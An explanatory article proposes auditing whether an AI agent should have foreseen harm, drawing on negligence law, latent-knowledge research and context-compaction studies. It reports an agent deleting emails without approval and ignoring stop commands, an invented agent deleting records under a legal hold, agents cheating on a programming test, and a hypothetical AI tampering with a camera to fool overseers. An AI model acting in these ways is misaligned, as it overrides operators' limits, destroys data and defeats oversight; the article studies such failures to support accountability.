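# How to Audit What an AI Agent Should Have Foreseen: Stronger Reference Models, Counterfactual Queries and Information Checks

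## What a foreseeability audit has to decide

A foreseeability audit is a proposed kind of investigation into whether an AI agent should have foreseen a harm it caused, even if nothing shows that it did. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands, reading files and acting on the results. The auditor examines the action record, which is the stored sequence of the agent's instructions, inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. The auditor then asks what was foreseeable at the decision point, a step in that record before the harmful action. The concepts come mostly from negligence law, and the methods mostly from research on language models' predictions, reasoning and reports of their own knowledge.

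In an invented case, an operator tells a coding agent to free 200 GB on a company server. At step 14 the agent lists a directory called old_snapshots, and the listing includes a file called HOLD.txt. The file contains a short notice of a legal order requiring the company to retain certain records, but the agent never opens it. At step 22 the agent deletes the whole directory, which held the only copy of those records. Between the two steps, the agent's written reasoning deals with disk space and does not mention the file.

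Nobody disputes these invented facts, and they still leave four findings open.

- The agent foresaw the loss. This is actual foresight: the agent represented the harm as a possible result before it acted. It would be the right finding if the reasoning at step 21 had noted that the snapshots might be under a legal hold and had gone on to the deletion anyway.
- The agent suspected something and avoided checking. Wilful blindness means suspecting that a fact is so and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Reasoning to the effect that HOLD.txt might be a reason to keep the directory, and so was better left unopened, would point this way.
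- The agent should have known. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that a court or an auditor attributes to an actor because it should have known, whether or not it did. The argument would rest on the file name in the listing at step 14 and on how little it would have cost to read the file.
- Nobody in the agent's position could have known. Suppose HOLD.txt had never existed and the order lay in a filing cabinet in the legal department.

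The invented record contains no sign of foresight or suspicion, so constructive knowledge is the natural candidate. The lack of any sign is weak evidence, though, because a model can compute something without writing it down. Suspicion separates wilful blindness from constructive knowledge. An agent that wondered about the file and avoided checking it is more at fault than one that carelessly never wondered. Criminal courts have a more exact test for wilful blindness, but they treat people in much the same way. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, notes that the wilfully blind face heavier penalties than people who lacked the knowledge for innocent reasons.

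### Foreseeability in negligence law

Negligence law deals with harm from carelessness, and foreseeability is one of its main limits. People are not liable for harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that people are excused for the harm they do only if they "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen" it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, credits that formulation with helping to shift the inquiry towards what a reasonable actor in the defendant's position would have anticipated. Holmes's wording covers three of the four findings: the actor foresaw the harm, could have foreseen it with due care (which includes taking the trouble to look), or could not have foreseen it even with due care.

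US courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the injured person care, whether the defendant's conduct fell short of that care, and whether the injury was close enough to the risk to count. A foreseeability audit most resembles the second question, which lawyers call breach. Abungu describes jurors deciding breach by weighing how likely an injury looked to a reasonable person in the defendant's place, how bad it would have been, and what precautions were available. The Hand formula puts this trade-off into symbols. Jurors go by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, and courts try hard to keep hindsight out.

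A person can be negligent even if the precise injury was not foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally negligent because they ran the same range of risks. Rane cites United Novelty Co. v. Daniels (1949), in which a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline in its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was liable even though nobody could have predicted the rat, because an explosion is an expected result of having gasoline near a flame.

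By the same logic, the agent in the invented case need not have been able to predict a retention order. It may be enough that the agent could have foreseen that somebody wanted the snapshots kept and that deletion might be permanent. Lawyers dispute how general such a description may be, with plaintiffs usually arguing for the general risk and defendants for the particular chain of events.

Being slow-witted is no defence either. In Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), which Rane also discusses, Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. Menlove pleaded that he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court still held him to the reasonable person's standard. Rane applies this to AI, arguing that a known tendency to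 erratic behaviour excuses neither a model nor the people behind it. The parallel with the invented case is loose, because Menlove had repeated warnings in plain words, while the agent had only a four-letter file name in a directory listing.

Rane adds that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. So even if most agents would have deleted the directory in the invented case, that alone would not show that this agent acted reasonably.

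### An objective standard for agents

Courts can argue about what was in a person's mind, but scholars disagree about whether AI agents have anything comparable. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. An auditor who had to settle this dispute first would never get to examine the agent's records.

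Ayres and Balkin get around this problem by using objective standards, which courts already apply to actors whose minds are inaccessible or who have none, such as corporations. Courts can ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who was nearly certain of a result as having intended it. Or they can set aside the actor's real intentions and compare the conduct with that of a hypothetical reasonable person, as in negligence. Ayres and Balkin want courts to use both approaches for AI, presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions and requiring reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and deploy it. Under either approach, the auditor has to establish what was foreseeable.

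Their argument against a subjective standard, one that depends on what the actor really thought, starts from why the law ever uses one. In Counterman v. Colorado, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that the defendant understood the threatening nature of the words, because a stricter rule would scare people out of lawful speech. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of prosecution, so it has no claim to leniency of its own. The argument is weaker when applied to users, who would be worse off if developers responded to a harsh standard by building agents that stop at every odd file name.

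The objective standard also needs a point of comparison, and Ayres and Balkin use a human one. They argue that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent. In the invented case, auditors should therefore expect the agent to have noticed at least what a competent system administrator would have. It is harder to decide whether they should expect more of an agent that can read a thousand files in the time an administrator reads one, and the Menlove haystack case does not settle that question.

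The audit assesses the agent's conduct. Who is liable for the harm is a separate legal question. Ayres and Balkin say that people and companies, not programs, are responsible. They may be responsible as principals for what an agent does on their behalf, for poor training or supervision, or for hosting a program that a reasonable person would know to be risky. In the invented case, the company might be at fault for keeping the only copy of such records in a directory called old_snapshots, even if the audit finds that the agent could not have known this.

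Abungu is concerned with what the developer could foresee. Abungu argues that agents are unpredictable because of design choices, such as preferring accuracy to interpretability, so courts should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not apply to the lost records in the invented case. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* would instead base liability on why the AI system failed. An auditor's finding could serve as evidence in any of these inquiries, but it would not decide them.

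### What a model knows and what it never learned

An audit could try to establish what the agent actually knew, instead of asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report honestly what it internally knows, including facts that its questioners cannot see. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast people like. Some sequences tamper with the camera. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond because of the tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The aim is to train another component, the reporter, to use that computation to say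 whether the diamond is still there.

During training, people can grade the reporter's answers only where they understand what happened. In those cases, a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge scores perfectly, but so does one that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when the video deceives the person, which is when the answer matters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

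The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, or success by luck. Plain questioning can also work well in practice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's single stated probability for an event with a belief inferred from many of its responses, and checks how well each predicts the model's other answers. The stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, but did significantly worse for weak ones.

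Suppose the whole effort succeeded, and the auditor in the invented case could read everything the agent knew at step 22. The readout might include the idea that a file named HOLD can mark a legal hold, which a language model could well have learned in training, and a link from that idea to this directory. That would be evidence of actual foresight, or at least suspicion. Or the readout might contain nothing about the file. The agent would then truthfully report that it had no belief about a retention order, and the auditor would be no closer to knowing whether it should have had one.

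These methods are meant to recover only what the model knows, so missing what it doesn't know is not a failure at their task. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which calls for solutions to the problem, limits it to questions whose right answer is "unambiguous and known by the model". Christiano and colleagues concede in passing that an AI system unaware that there could be an adversary cannot defend anyone against one.

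Friedl and colleagues call a fact observable for an agent at a given decision if the agent has immediate access to it then, and latent if not. Neptune was latent for astronomers, who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In the invented case, the contents of the unopened file HOLD.txt were latent for the agent, which could have read them with one command. Research on latent knowledge is mostly about models that know more than their questioners, but after the invented deletion the auditor knows about the order and the agent may never have known.

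*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows formally that if an agent perceives two things identically when it meets them separately, it gives the same self-report for both, so even an honest report cannot indicate that they differ. According to the paper, the agent can learn of such a blind spot only from another agent that tells the two apart. For example, a HOLD.txt containing a court order and a HOLD.txt containing an old joke look alike to an agent that has read only the listing. In the invented case, however, the agent could have removed the blind spot by opening the file, and constructive knowledge depends on whether it should have done so.

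People who design oversight for AI systems have also run into this limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output. The paper acknowledges that this would not address harm from an accidental side effect the system did not know about. johnswentworth (2022) raises the same objection in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*.

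### Three tests

To establish constructive knowledge, an auditor needs evidence from outside the agent's own beliefs. In an information check, the auditor examines the action record and the agent's tools and permissions to see whether the needed fact was in the agent's context or within its reach. In a reference-model test, the auditor gives another, usually more capable, model the record up to the decision point, without the outcome, to see whether the harm was predictable from there. With counterfactual queries and re-runs, the auditor asks the agent about changed facts, or restarts it from a recorded step, to see whether a given fact would have changed its prediction or action.

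Researchers have tried parts of each test separately, often for other purposes. Combining the tests into one audit is a proposal that has not yet been tried.

In the invented case, the information check would start with the listing at step 14 and whether the agent had permission to read HOLD.txt. A reference model would see the same listing and might flag the file. A re-run could show the agent the text of the notice before step 22. If the agent still deleted the directory, its failure to open the file would not explain the loss.

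## Fixing the decision point, the harm and the threshold

Before running any test, the auditor should write down the step at which they will judge foreseeability, the harm in question, and how likely that harm had to look to count as foreseeable. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the finding. Because the auditor knows how the task ended, they may be tempted to make the choices afterwards to fit the answer that already seems right. Writing them down first lets other people challenge the choices and check that they came before the results, though it doesn't make them correct.

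*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compute whether an accident was foreseeable, using the example of a self-driving car that hits a child who has run into the road after a ball. The paper includes no experiment, and its figures are illustrative except for the prices of deaths and injuries. It is mainly a call for other researchers to solve the problems it lists, but its arithmetic is complete enough to show how much the result depends on each choice.

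### The decision point

Kraus and colleagues must choose when to compute the chance of an accident. The moment could be as early as when somebody switches the car on, or as late as the last instant the car can act. They look for it in the "zone of potential", which opens when the car can predict the accident with some accuracy and closes when the car can no longer prevent it. Somebody has to set the zone separately for each vehicle and situation.

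In the residential example, the chosen decision point is three seconds before the collision, because the car cannot predict the collision at four seconds and cannot avoid it at two. In the busy highway example, the chosen point is two seconds before the collision. At four seconds, the car has not seen the ball. At three, it sees the ball but does not expect a child, because the ball could have come from the vehicle in front. At one second, the collision is unavoidable.

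Moving the decision point one second earlier or later can change the audit's result. Three seconds before the residential collision, the estimated chance of killing the child is 60%. Four seconds before it, the estimated chance of no accident is 100%, so an auditor who chose that moment would clear the car.

For an agent, the zone is measured in steps instead of seconds. In the invented case, it opens at step 14, when the listing puts the name HOLD.txt in the agent's context, and closes just before the deletion at step 22. Step 21, the last step before the deletion, seems the best default because the agent has all the information it is going to have and can still stop. The invented agent can open a file as easily at step 21 as at step 15, whereas a car loses options as it gets closer to the child.

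Some agents lose the ability to prevent a harm before it occurs. Suppose the agent in the invented case had instead started a background job at step 18 that would delete the directory a few minutes later, and had no permission to cancel it. The deletion would still appear in the action record at step 22, but the zone would have closed before step 18, so the decision point would be step 17. The auditor therefore has to look for the last step at which the agent could have prevented the harm, which may come well before the harm appears in the record.

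The start of the zone needs to be redefined before an audit can use it. In the car examples, it depends on when the car itself predicts the accident. Under that rule, an agent that never predicts anything has no zone, so the audit would excuse the inattention it is meant to detect. Menlove tried much the same defence over his haystack. It is safer to start the zone when the relevant information enters the agent's context or comes within its reach, whatever the agent made of it. In the highway example, the car supposedly does not predict an accident at three seconds, yet the paper's table gives a 20% chance of a child's death at that moment, a risk most people would want a car to react to.

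Kraus and colleagues also consider showing how foreseeability changes over time instead of fixing a single moment. In the invented case, an auditor could ask the same question at every step from 14 to 21 to see whether the danger became more apparent as the agent worked. This would be informative, but asking eight times gives eight chances of a positive answer, so the auditor should still choose in advance which step's answer will count.

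### Describing the harm

An auditor could make the harm in the invented case seem foreseeable or unforeseeable by choosing how to describe it. "Some data loss" was certain from the start, because the operator had asked the agent to free 200 GB. But "loss of these records under this order" was almost impossible to predict for anyone who had not read the notice.

Adding detail to a description of an event can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Almost any accident, described in full, would therefore have seemed very improbable the day before.

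Courts deal with this by separating the type of harm from the exact mechanism. The usual example is the flaming-rat case, in which Daniels, the young man cleaning the machines, died in the explosion. His family sued and won, and the employer appealed to the Supreme Court of Mississippi (Fletcher Law Office, *Rat on Fire*). Rane explains that the court upheld the verdict because an explosion was foreseeable, even if the rat was not. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case that applied foreseeability at least as broadly. A taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

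The rat may have mattered less than law students are taught. *The Flaming Rat Case*, a post on the law blog Abnormal Use, points out that the opinion mentions no witness who could confirm the story, and that anyone who saw the rat would almost certainly have died. According to the post, the court said the rat made no difference to its decision, which relied on the employer's duty to warn workers not to use gasoline around open flames and to enforce that rule.

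If that reading is right, the case is more useful to an auditor. A rule against gasoline near open flames prevents explosions whether a rat, a dropped rag or a draught brings the two together, so the description of the harm can leave the rat out. An auditor can similarly identify the precaution the agent skipped, then describe the harm that precaution guards against. In the invented case, the precaution was to read the file marked HOLD, or ask the operator, before deleting everything around it. That protects files somebody needs, whether for a court order, a tax inspection or an unfinished project, so a fair description of the harm would be "permanent loss of files that somebody had a reason to keep".

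However, courts do not use a single level of description. When they consider how closely the injury is connected to the negligence, they ask whether it was "of the same general nature" as the foreseeable risk, but Abungu notes that a claim can still fail at this stage because the chain of events was unexpected. Abungu also reports Jonathan Cardi's survey of US case law, which found that courts split almost equally over what must be foreseeable when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care. Some ask about the harm, some about harm to the particular plaintiff, some about the risk, and some about foreseeability in general.

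Two courts can describe the same death differently. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts casebook, excerpts Zokhrabov v. Park (2011), in which a train struck a man crossing in front of it and threw part of his body 100 feet into the plaintiff. The trial judge called this "tragically bizarre" and ruled for the defendant. The appellate court considered the general danger instead, and said it was axiomatic that pedestrians on or near active tracks are at great risk of severe or fatal injury.

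A description should also specify who bears the loss. In Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad (1928), another of the cases Abungu discusses, a guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a bystander some distance away. The court held that the railroad owed her no duty because harm to her was not reasonably predictable. In the invented case, the loss falls on the company and perhaps also on whoever obtained the legal order, and the agent might have had reason to think of only one of them.

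Sometimes it is better to split the harm. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) treated the collision and the sinking as separate harms. The attendant could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, but if he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help from two nearby tugs that had pumps. The barge's owner could therefore recover all of the collision damages but only two thirds of the damages from the sinking.

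The harm in the invented case can be divided in a similar way. The agent may have had reason to suspect that somebody wanted the snapshots, but no reason to suspect that the company had no other copy. If so, the auditor should assess separately whether "deletion of files somebody wanted" and "permanent loss of those files" were foreseeable. The auditor can also write one wider and one narrower version of the main description. If the harm turns out to be foreseeable only under the widest wording, the auditor should tell readers.

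### The Hand formula

Earlier courts had disagreed about when an attendant's absence made a barge owner liable. Hand explained that no general rule was possible, because the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

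The right-hand side is the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $100, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it costs $30 but not if it costs $300.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He considered the short January days and the wartime traffic, in which tugs constantly shifted barges, and concluded that it was fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours unless the attendant had an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, because a barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

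Kraus and colleagues do supply numbers. They calculate B by comparing the real car's best course of action, by its own measure of costs, with that of a reasonable autonomous vehicle. Experts would define "reasonable" through a library of driving scenarios, revising each set until they accept the vehicle's behaviour in it. Kraus and colleagues chose not to compare the car with a human driver because a car may predict better than a person at high speed but be worse at understanding a cyclist who is trying to make eye contact. For L, they use the US National Safety Council's average costs of motor vehicle crashes: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for a crash without injury.

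In the residential street, carrying on costs the car 9,000, for travel time and safety requirements. Stopping abruptly when the ball appears costs 37,000, so the burden is 28,000. Three seconds before the collision, the chances are 60% for a death, 25% for a serious injury and 15% for no accident. The expected loss is

0.60 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100 = 1,162,965

This is far more than 28,000, so Kraus and colleagues class the accident as foreseeable.

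On the highway, carrying on costs 36,000. If the car stops abruptly, the vehicle behind will run into it and may injure or kill the passengers, which raises the cost to 1,914,000. The burden is therefore 1,878,000. Two seconds before the collision, the chances are 45% for a death, 15% for a serious injury and 40% for no accident:

0.45 × 1,869,000 + 0.15 × 162,000 + 0.40 × 7,100 = 868,190

This is less than the burden, so they class the accident as unforeseeable and the car's conduct as acceptable.

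Some of these inputs are doubtful. The calculation uses $7,100 for "no accident", the figure for a crash without injury, though setting it to zero would not change either result. The highway burden matters more. Kraus and colleagues do not break it down, but it is $9,000 more than the figure for one death, so they seem to treat a passenger's possible death as certain. If they had given that death the same 45% chance as the child's, the burden would be about $850,000, and the highway accident would become foreseeable.

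They acknowledge that B comes from the car's reward structure and L from accident costs, so somebody has to put both on the same scale. They also acknowledge that there are few recorded accidents to test the method on and no agreed answers to compare the results with.

### Predictable harms and worthwhile precautions

On the highway, the car has a 60% chance of killing or seriously injuring a child, but the method classes the accident as unforeseeable. The high burden accounts for nearly all of this result, although Kraus and colleagues also attribute it to the lower probability. With the residential burden of 28,000, the highway accident would pass the threshold for foreseeability by a factor of 31.

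The table extends their method to two moments for which they give probabilities but no result, and it uses the same burden for both. They point out that the burden would probably be lower at an earlier moment.

| Moment | Chance of death or serious injury | Expected loss | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street, 4 seconds before | 0% | 7,100 | 28,000 | Unforeseeable |
| Residential street, 3 seconds before | 85% | 1,162,965 | 28,000 | Foreseeable |
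| Highway, 2 seconds before | 60% | 868,190 | 1,878,000 | Unforeseeable |
| Highway, 1 second before | 100% | 1,869,000 | 1,878,000 | Unforeseeable |

In the last row the child's death is certain, and the method still classes it as unforeseeable.

The highway result may well be right as a judgement on the car's conduct. Braking could kill the passengers, and a driver who carried on for that reason might not be negligent. But the driver would still have seen the danger. The Hand formula tests whether somebody should have taken a precaution, and probability is only one of its inputs. Hand dealt with predictability in a separate sentence, remarking that careless work amid the haste of the harbour was "not beyond reasonable expectation". *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Fowler Harper, who in 1931 described foresight as "the probability of harm resulting from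 conduct", a definition that does not include the burden of precautions.

Kraus and colleagues have an understandable reason for using the formula. Manufacturers currently set bounds on variables such as speed from simulations, and a child who never appeared in a simulation falls outside them. Because the formula gives weight to the value of a child's life, it can account for a rare event that the simulations missed. That value is a good reason to slow down near a rolling ball, but it has no effect on how likely a child is to appear. Kraus and colleagues also suggest using the ratio of expected loss to burden, which is about 42 in the residential street, to measure how foreseeable an accident was. Doubling the price put on a death would nearly double that ratio without making the accident any easier to predict.

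The invented case has the opposite problem. Let B be $20, the cost of the few minutes the operator would need to answer a question about HOLD.txt, and let L be $400,000, the cost of losing the records. The precaution is worth taking if P is greater than 20 / 400,000, or one in 20,000. At a probability of one in 10,000, the expected loss is $40, so the agent should have asked, even though hardly anyone would call an event that unlikely predictable.

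The formula might give the same answer without HOLD.txt. Suppose that one in 10,000 routine clean-ups on servers like the one in the invented case destroyed records of that value. Under the formula, the agent should then ask before every clean-up, whether or not the directory contains the file. If the result is the same with and without the only warning sign, it cannot show that the agent missed a warning.

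Cheaper precautions make the threshold harder to apply because they lower the break-even probability. If opening the file in the invented case cost one cent, the break-even probability would be one in 40 million, and nobody could estimate a probability that small with any confidence. Even checking an estimate of one in 20,000 would take tens of thousands of comparable deletions. The dispute would then be about whether the burden is really that low. An operator who has to answer a question before each of 10,000 clean-ups will probably stop reading the questions long before the one that matters. The simple formula also assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If asking would prevent only half of the losses, the break-even probability in the invented case doubles to 0.01%.

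P and L also have to refer to the same harm. If the auditor in the invented case asks about "permanent loss of files that somebody had a reason to keep", many of the losses that fit will be minor, such as an afternoon spent redoing a report. Multiplying the probability of any such loss by the $400,000 for these records would exaggerate the expected loss. The auditor should price the different outcomes separately and add them up, as Kraus and colleagues do for deaths and injuries.

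The audit should therefore report two findings. The first is how probable the described harm was at the decision point, and whether that probability reached a threshold set in advance. The second is whether a named precaution was worth its burden, with ranges rather than single figures for B and L. The second finding uses the probability from the first, but neither can replace the other.

The law sets no number for the first threshold, and courts tend to resist quantifying such standards. Rane's earlier paper describes McCullough v. State (1983), in which a trial judge told the jury that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed, holding that the concept is "inherently qualitative". That case was about the standard of proof, not foreseeability, but an auditor who picks 5% or 20% has no better authority for that number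 than the judge had for seven and a half. The choice is easier to defend if the auditor also compares the harm's probability with the ordinary figure for similar actions. If the probability is 2% and the ordinary figure for such deletions is 0.01%, something in the directory made the harm 200 times more likely, even though 2% may not sound predictable. The auditor could set a minimum for that increase as well as for the probability itself.

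Suppose that in the invented case the auditor set the threshold at 5%, the tests gave a probability of 2%, and the average loss under the chosen description was $5,000. The expected loss would be $100, compared with a burden of $20. The auditor would report that the harm was below the predictability threshold but that the agent should still have asked. That would support criticising the agent for not checking, but not for ignoring a danger already apparent from the listing.

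## Checking whether the agent had or could get the information

For the information check, the auditor lists the facts from which the harm follows, then works out whether the agent had each fact at the decision point or could have got it. The list should be complete enough that a competent reader who knew everything on it would expect the harm. Each fact goes into one of five classes:

- The fact was in the agent's context at the decision point. The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step, including instructions, its earlier reasoning and the results of its commands.
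- The fact appeared earlier in the action record, but the agent's software had dropped it or summarised it away.
- The agent could have obtained it with its tools, at a cost that the auditor states.
- The model probably learned it in training.
- The fact was unavailable.

In the invented case, the decision point is step 21 and the harm is "permanent loss of files that somebody had a reason to keep".

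| Fact in the invented case | Class | Source or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The planned command will delete everything in old_snapshots | In context | The agent's own plan |
| The directory contains a file called HOLD.txt | In context | Listing at step 14 |
| "Hold" can refer to a legal order to keep records | Probably learned in training | General knowledge |
| HOLD.txt contains notice of such an order | Obtainable | One command, about a second |
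| The directory contains records that the order covers | Obtainable | A few more commands, to compare the notice with the files |
| The company has no other copy | Perhaps obtainable | A $20 question to the operator, who may not have known |

The file name and the usual meanings of "hold" gave the agent a reason to open the file. They did not establish that anyone needed the snapshots, but the notice would have. The lack of a second copy was harder to discover, so the findings on deletion and on permanent loss may differ.

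To confirm that the agent could have obtained a fact, the auditor should run the relevant command with the agent's permissions on a copy of the system. If the agent could list a file but not open it, the contents were unavailable unless it could have asked someone for them.

### Facts that drop out of the context

In the invented case, the agent's software never dropped any information. On longer tasks it often does, because the agent produces more text than the model can take in. The software then has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents do this, and the coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

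Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without approval. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explains that this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop.

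Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned that incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In 100 sessions, their agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the instruction.

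Summaries seem especially likely to omit warnings. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. Losses also accumulate because each summary draws on the last. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two.

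Suppose a compaction at step 17 of the invented case had reduced the listing to "210 GB of old snapshots". The name HOLD.txt would then fall into the second class, and the agent could not have reacted to it at step 21. But if the agent wrote the summary itself, the auditor can still ask whether it was careless to leave the name out. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. With that setup, the name would count as obtainable.

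A lost warning may not have caused the harm, so the auditor should check whether the warning was lost before the harmful behavior began. In the programming test, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

Compaction can also damage the evidence. Some software keeps old commands but replaces their results with placeholders. An auditor who receives only that version may think the agent never saw a listing that was once in its context. Placeholders, commands without results and missing step numbers are signs of an incomplete record. An auditor with the full log may make the opposite mistake and assume the model could still see text that was no longer in its context at the decision point.

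Storing the exact input the model received at each step solves both problems. If that input wasn't stored, the auditor can repeat a harmless command, such as a directory listing, on a backup from the same date. If neither is possible, the auditor should class the fact as unknown rather than unavailable, because classing it as unavailable would reward developers for keeping poor records.

### Testing whether a context is sufficient

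Once the auditor knows what was in the context, the next step is to test whether it supported the conclusion. The best-developed method comes from research on retrieval systems, which fetch documents and give them to a model along with a question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether such systems give wrong answers because information is missing or because the model fails to use it. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question.

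For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to tell where Bob was born. It is enough if the context also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. These facts can be in different places, as long as the reader doesn't have to invent a connection between them.

In one study, models judged whether a context was sufficient to answer a question, using only those two texts. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Searching the context for the known correct answer matched them on 81%.

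An auditor in the invented case could give a model everything in the agent's context at step 21 and ask whether the deletion would permanently destroy files that somebody had a reason to keep. That context isn't enough to answer the question, because the listing doesn't include the text of the notice in HOLD.txt. The auditor would then add that text and ask again, then add the fact that no other copy of the files existed and ask once more. Comparing the answers would show which facts the conclusion depends on.

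A reasonable person often has to check before the evidence is conclusive, so the auditor should also ask the weaker question of whether anything here gives a reason to look further before deleting. The file name may be enough. Nobody has tested this method on action records. Joren and colleagues mostly used contexts of up to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the agents Salle and colleagues tested typically produced several hundred thousand.

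A context can also be sufficient for the wrong conclusion, since the definition allows false information. If the directory in the invented case had contained a false note that nightly backups covered everything in it, the agent would have had good grounds to think the deletion was recoverable, and the auditor should count that in the agent's favour.

Even when the context was insufficient, the models in the study answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, but Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of them. They checked by asking the same questions without any documents. An auditor can similarly ask the agent's model, without the action record, what a file called HOLD.txt might mean in a directory of old backups. If the model usually mentions a legal hold, it probably learned that in training. It cannot have learned in training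 about an event after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

Hindsight can also bias the list of facts. Two signs of this are that every item points towards the harm and that the list uses descriptions the agent never had, such as "a legal notice" when the agent had seen only a file name. The remedy is to have someone who does not know the outcome go through the record up to the decision point and list everything that bears on whether the action is safe. In the invented case, that person would probably also note that the directory's name suggests old material and that the operator had asked for more space. A model can judge whether the facts are sufficient without being given the answer, so it can check the list too, provided nobody has told it the outcome.

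### Facts that are present but easy to miss

A model can fail to act on a fact in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the lost instruction right after compaction, their agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested separately whether models could find information and whether they could use it. They put the information needed for a short problem at the start and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy often dropped even when the filler was only blank space. Larger models were usually less affected. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 percentage points in the blank-space test,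 and Gemini improved on one set of problems.

These are old models, and newer ones are better at finding single facts. In *MINTEval* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite recalled single facts from long, confusing histories more than 80% of the time. Combining facts is harder. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the performance of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 points as the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Performance fell most on questions that required combining information from several documents, with one model dropping from 93% to 61%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found an even wider gap between finding and combining facts in a single model. The model retrieved facts perfectly at up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at tracking a value through six steps had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

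Position matters too. The three models in *General Decision Models* (2026) made least use of evidence near the middle of the context.

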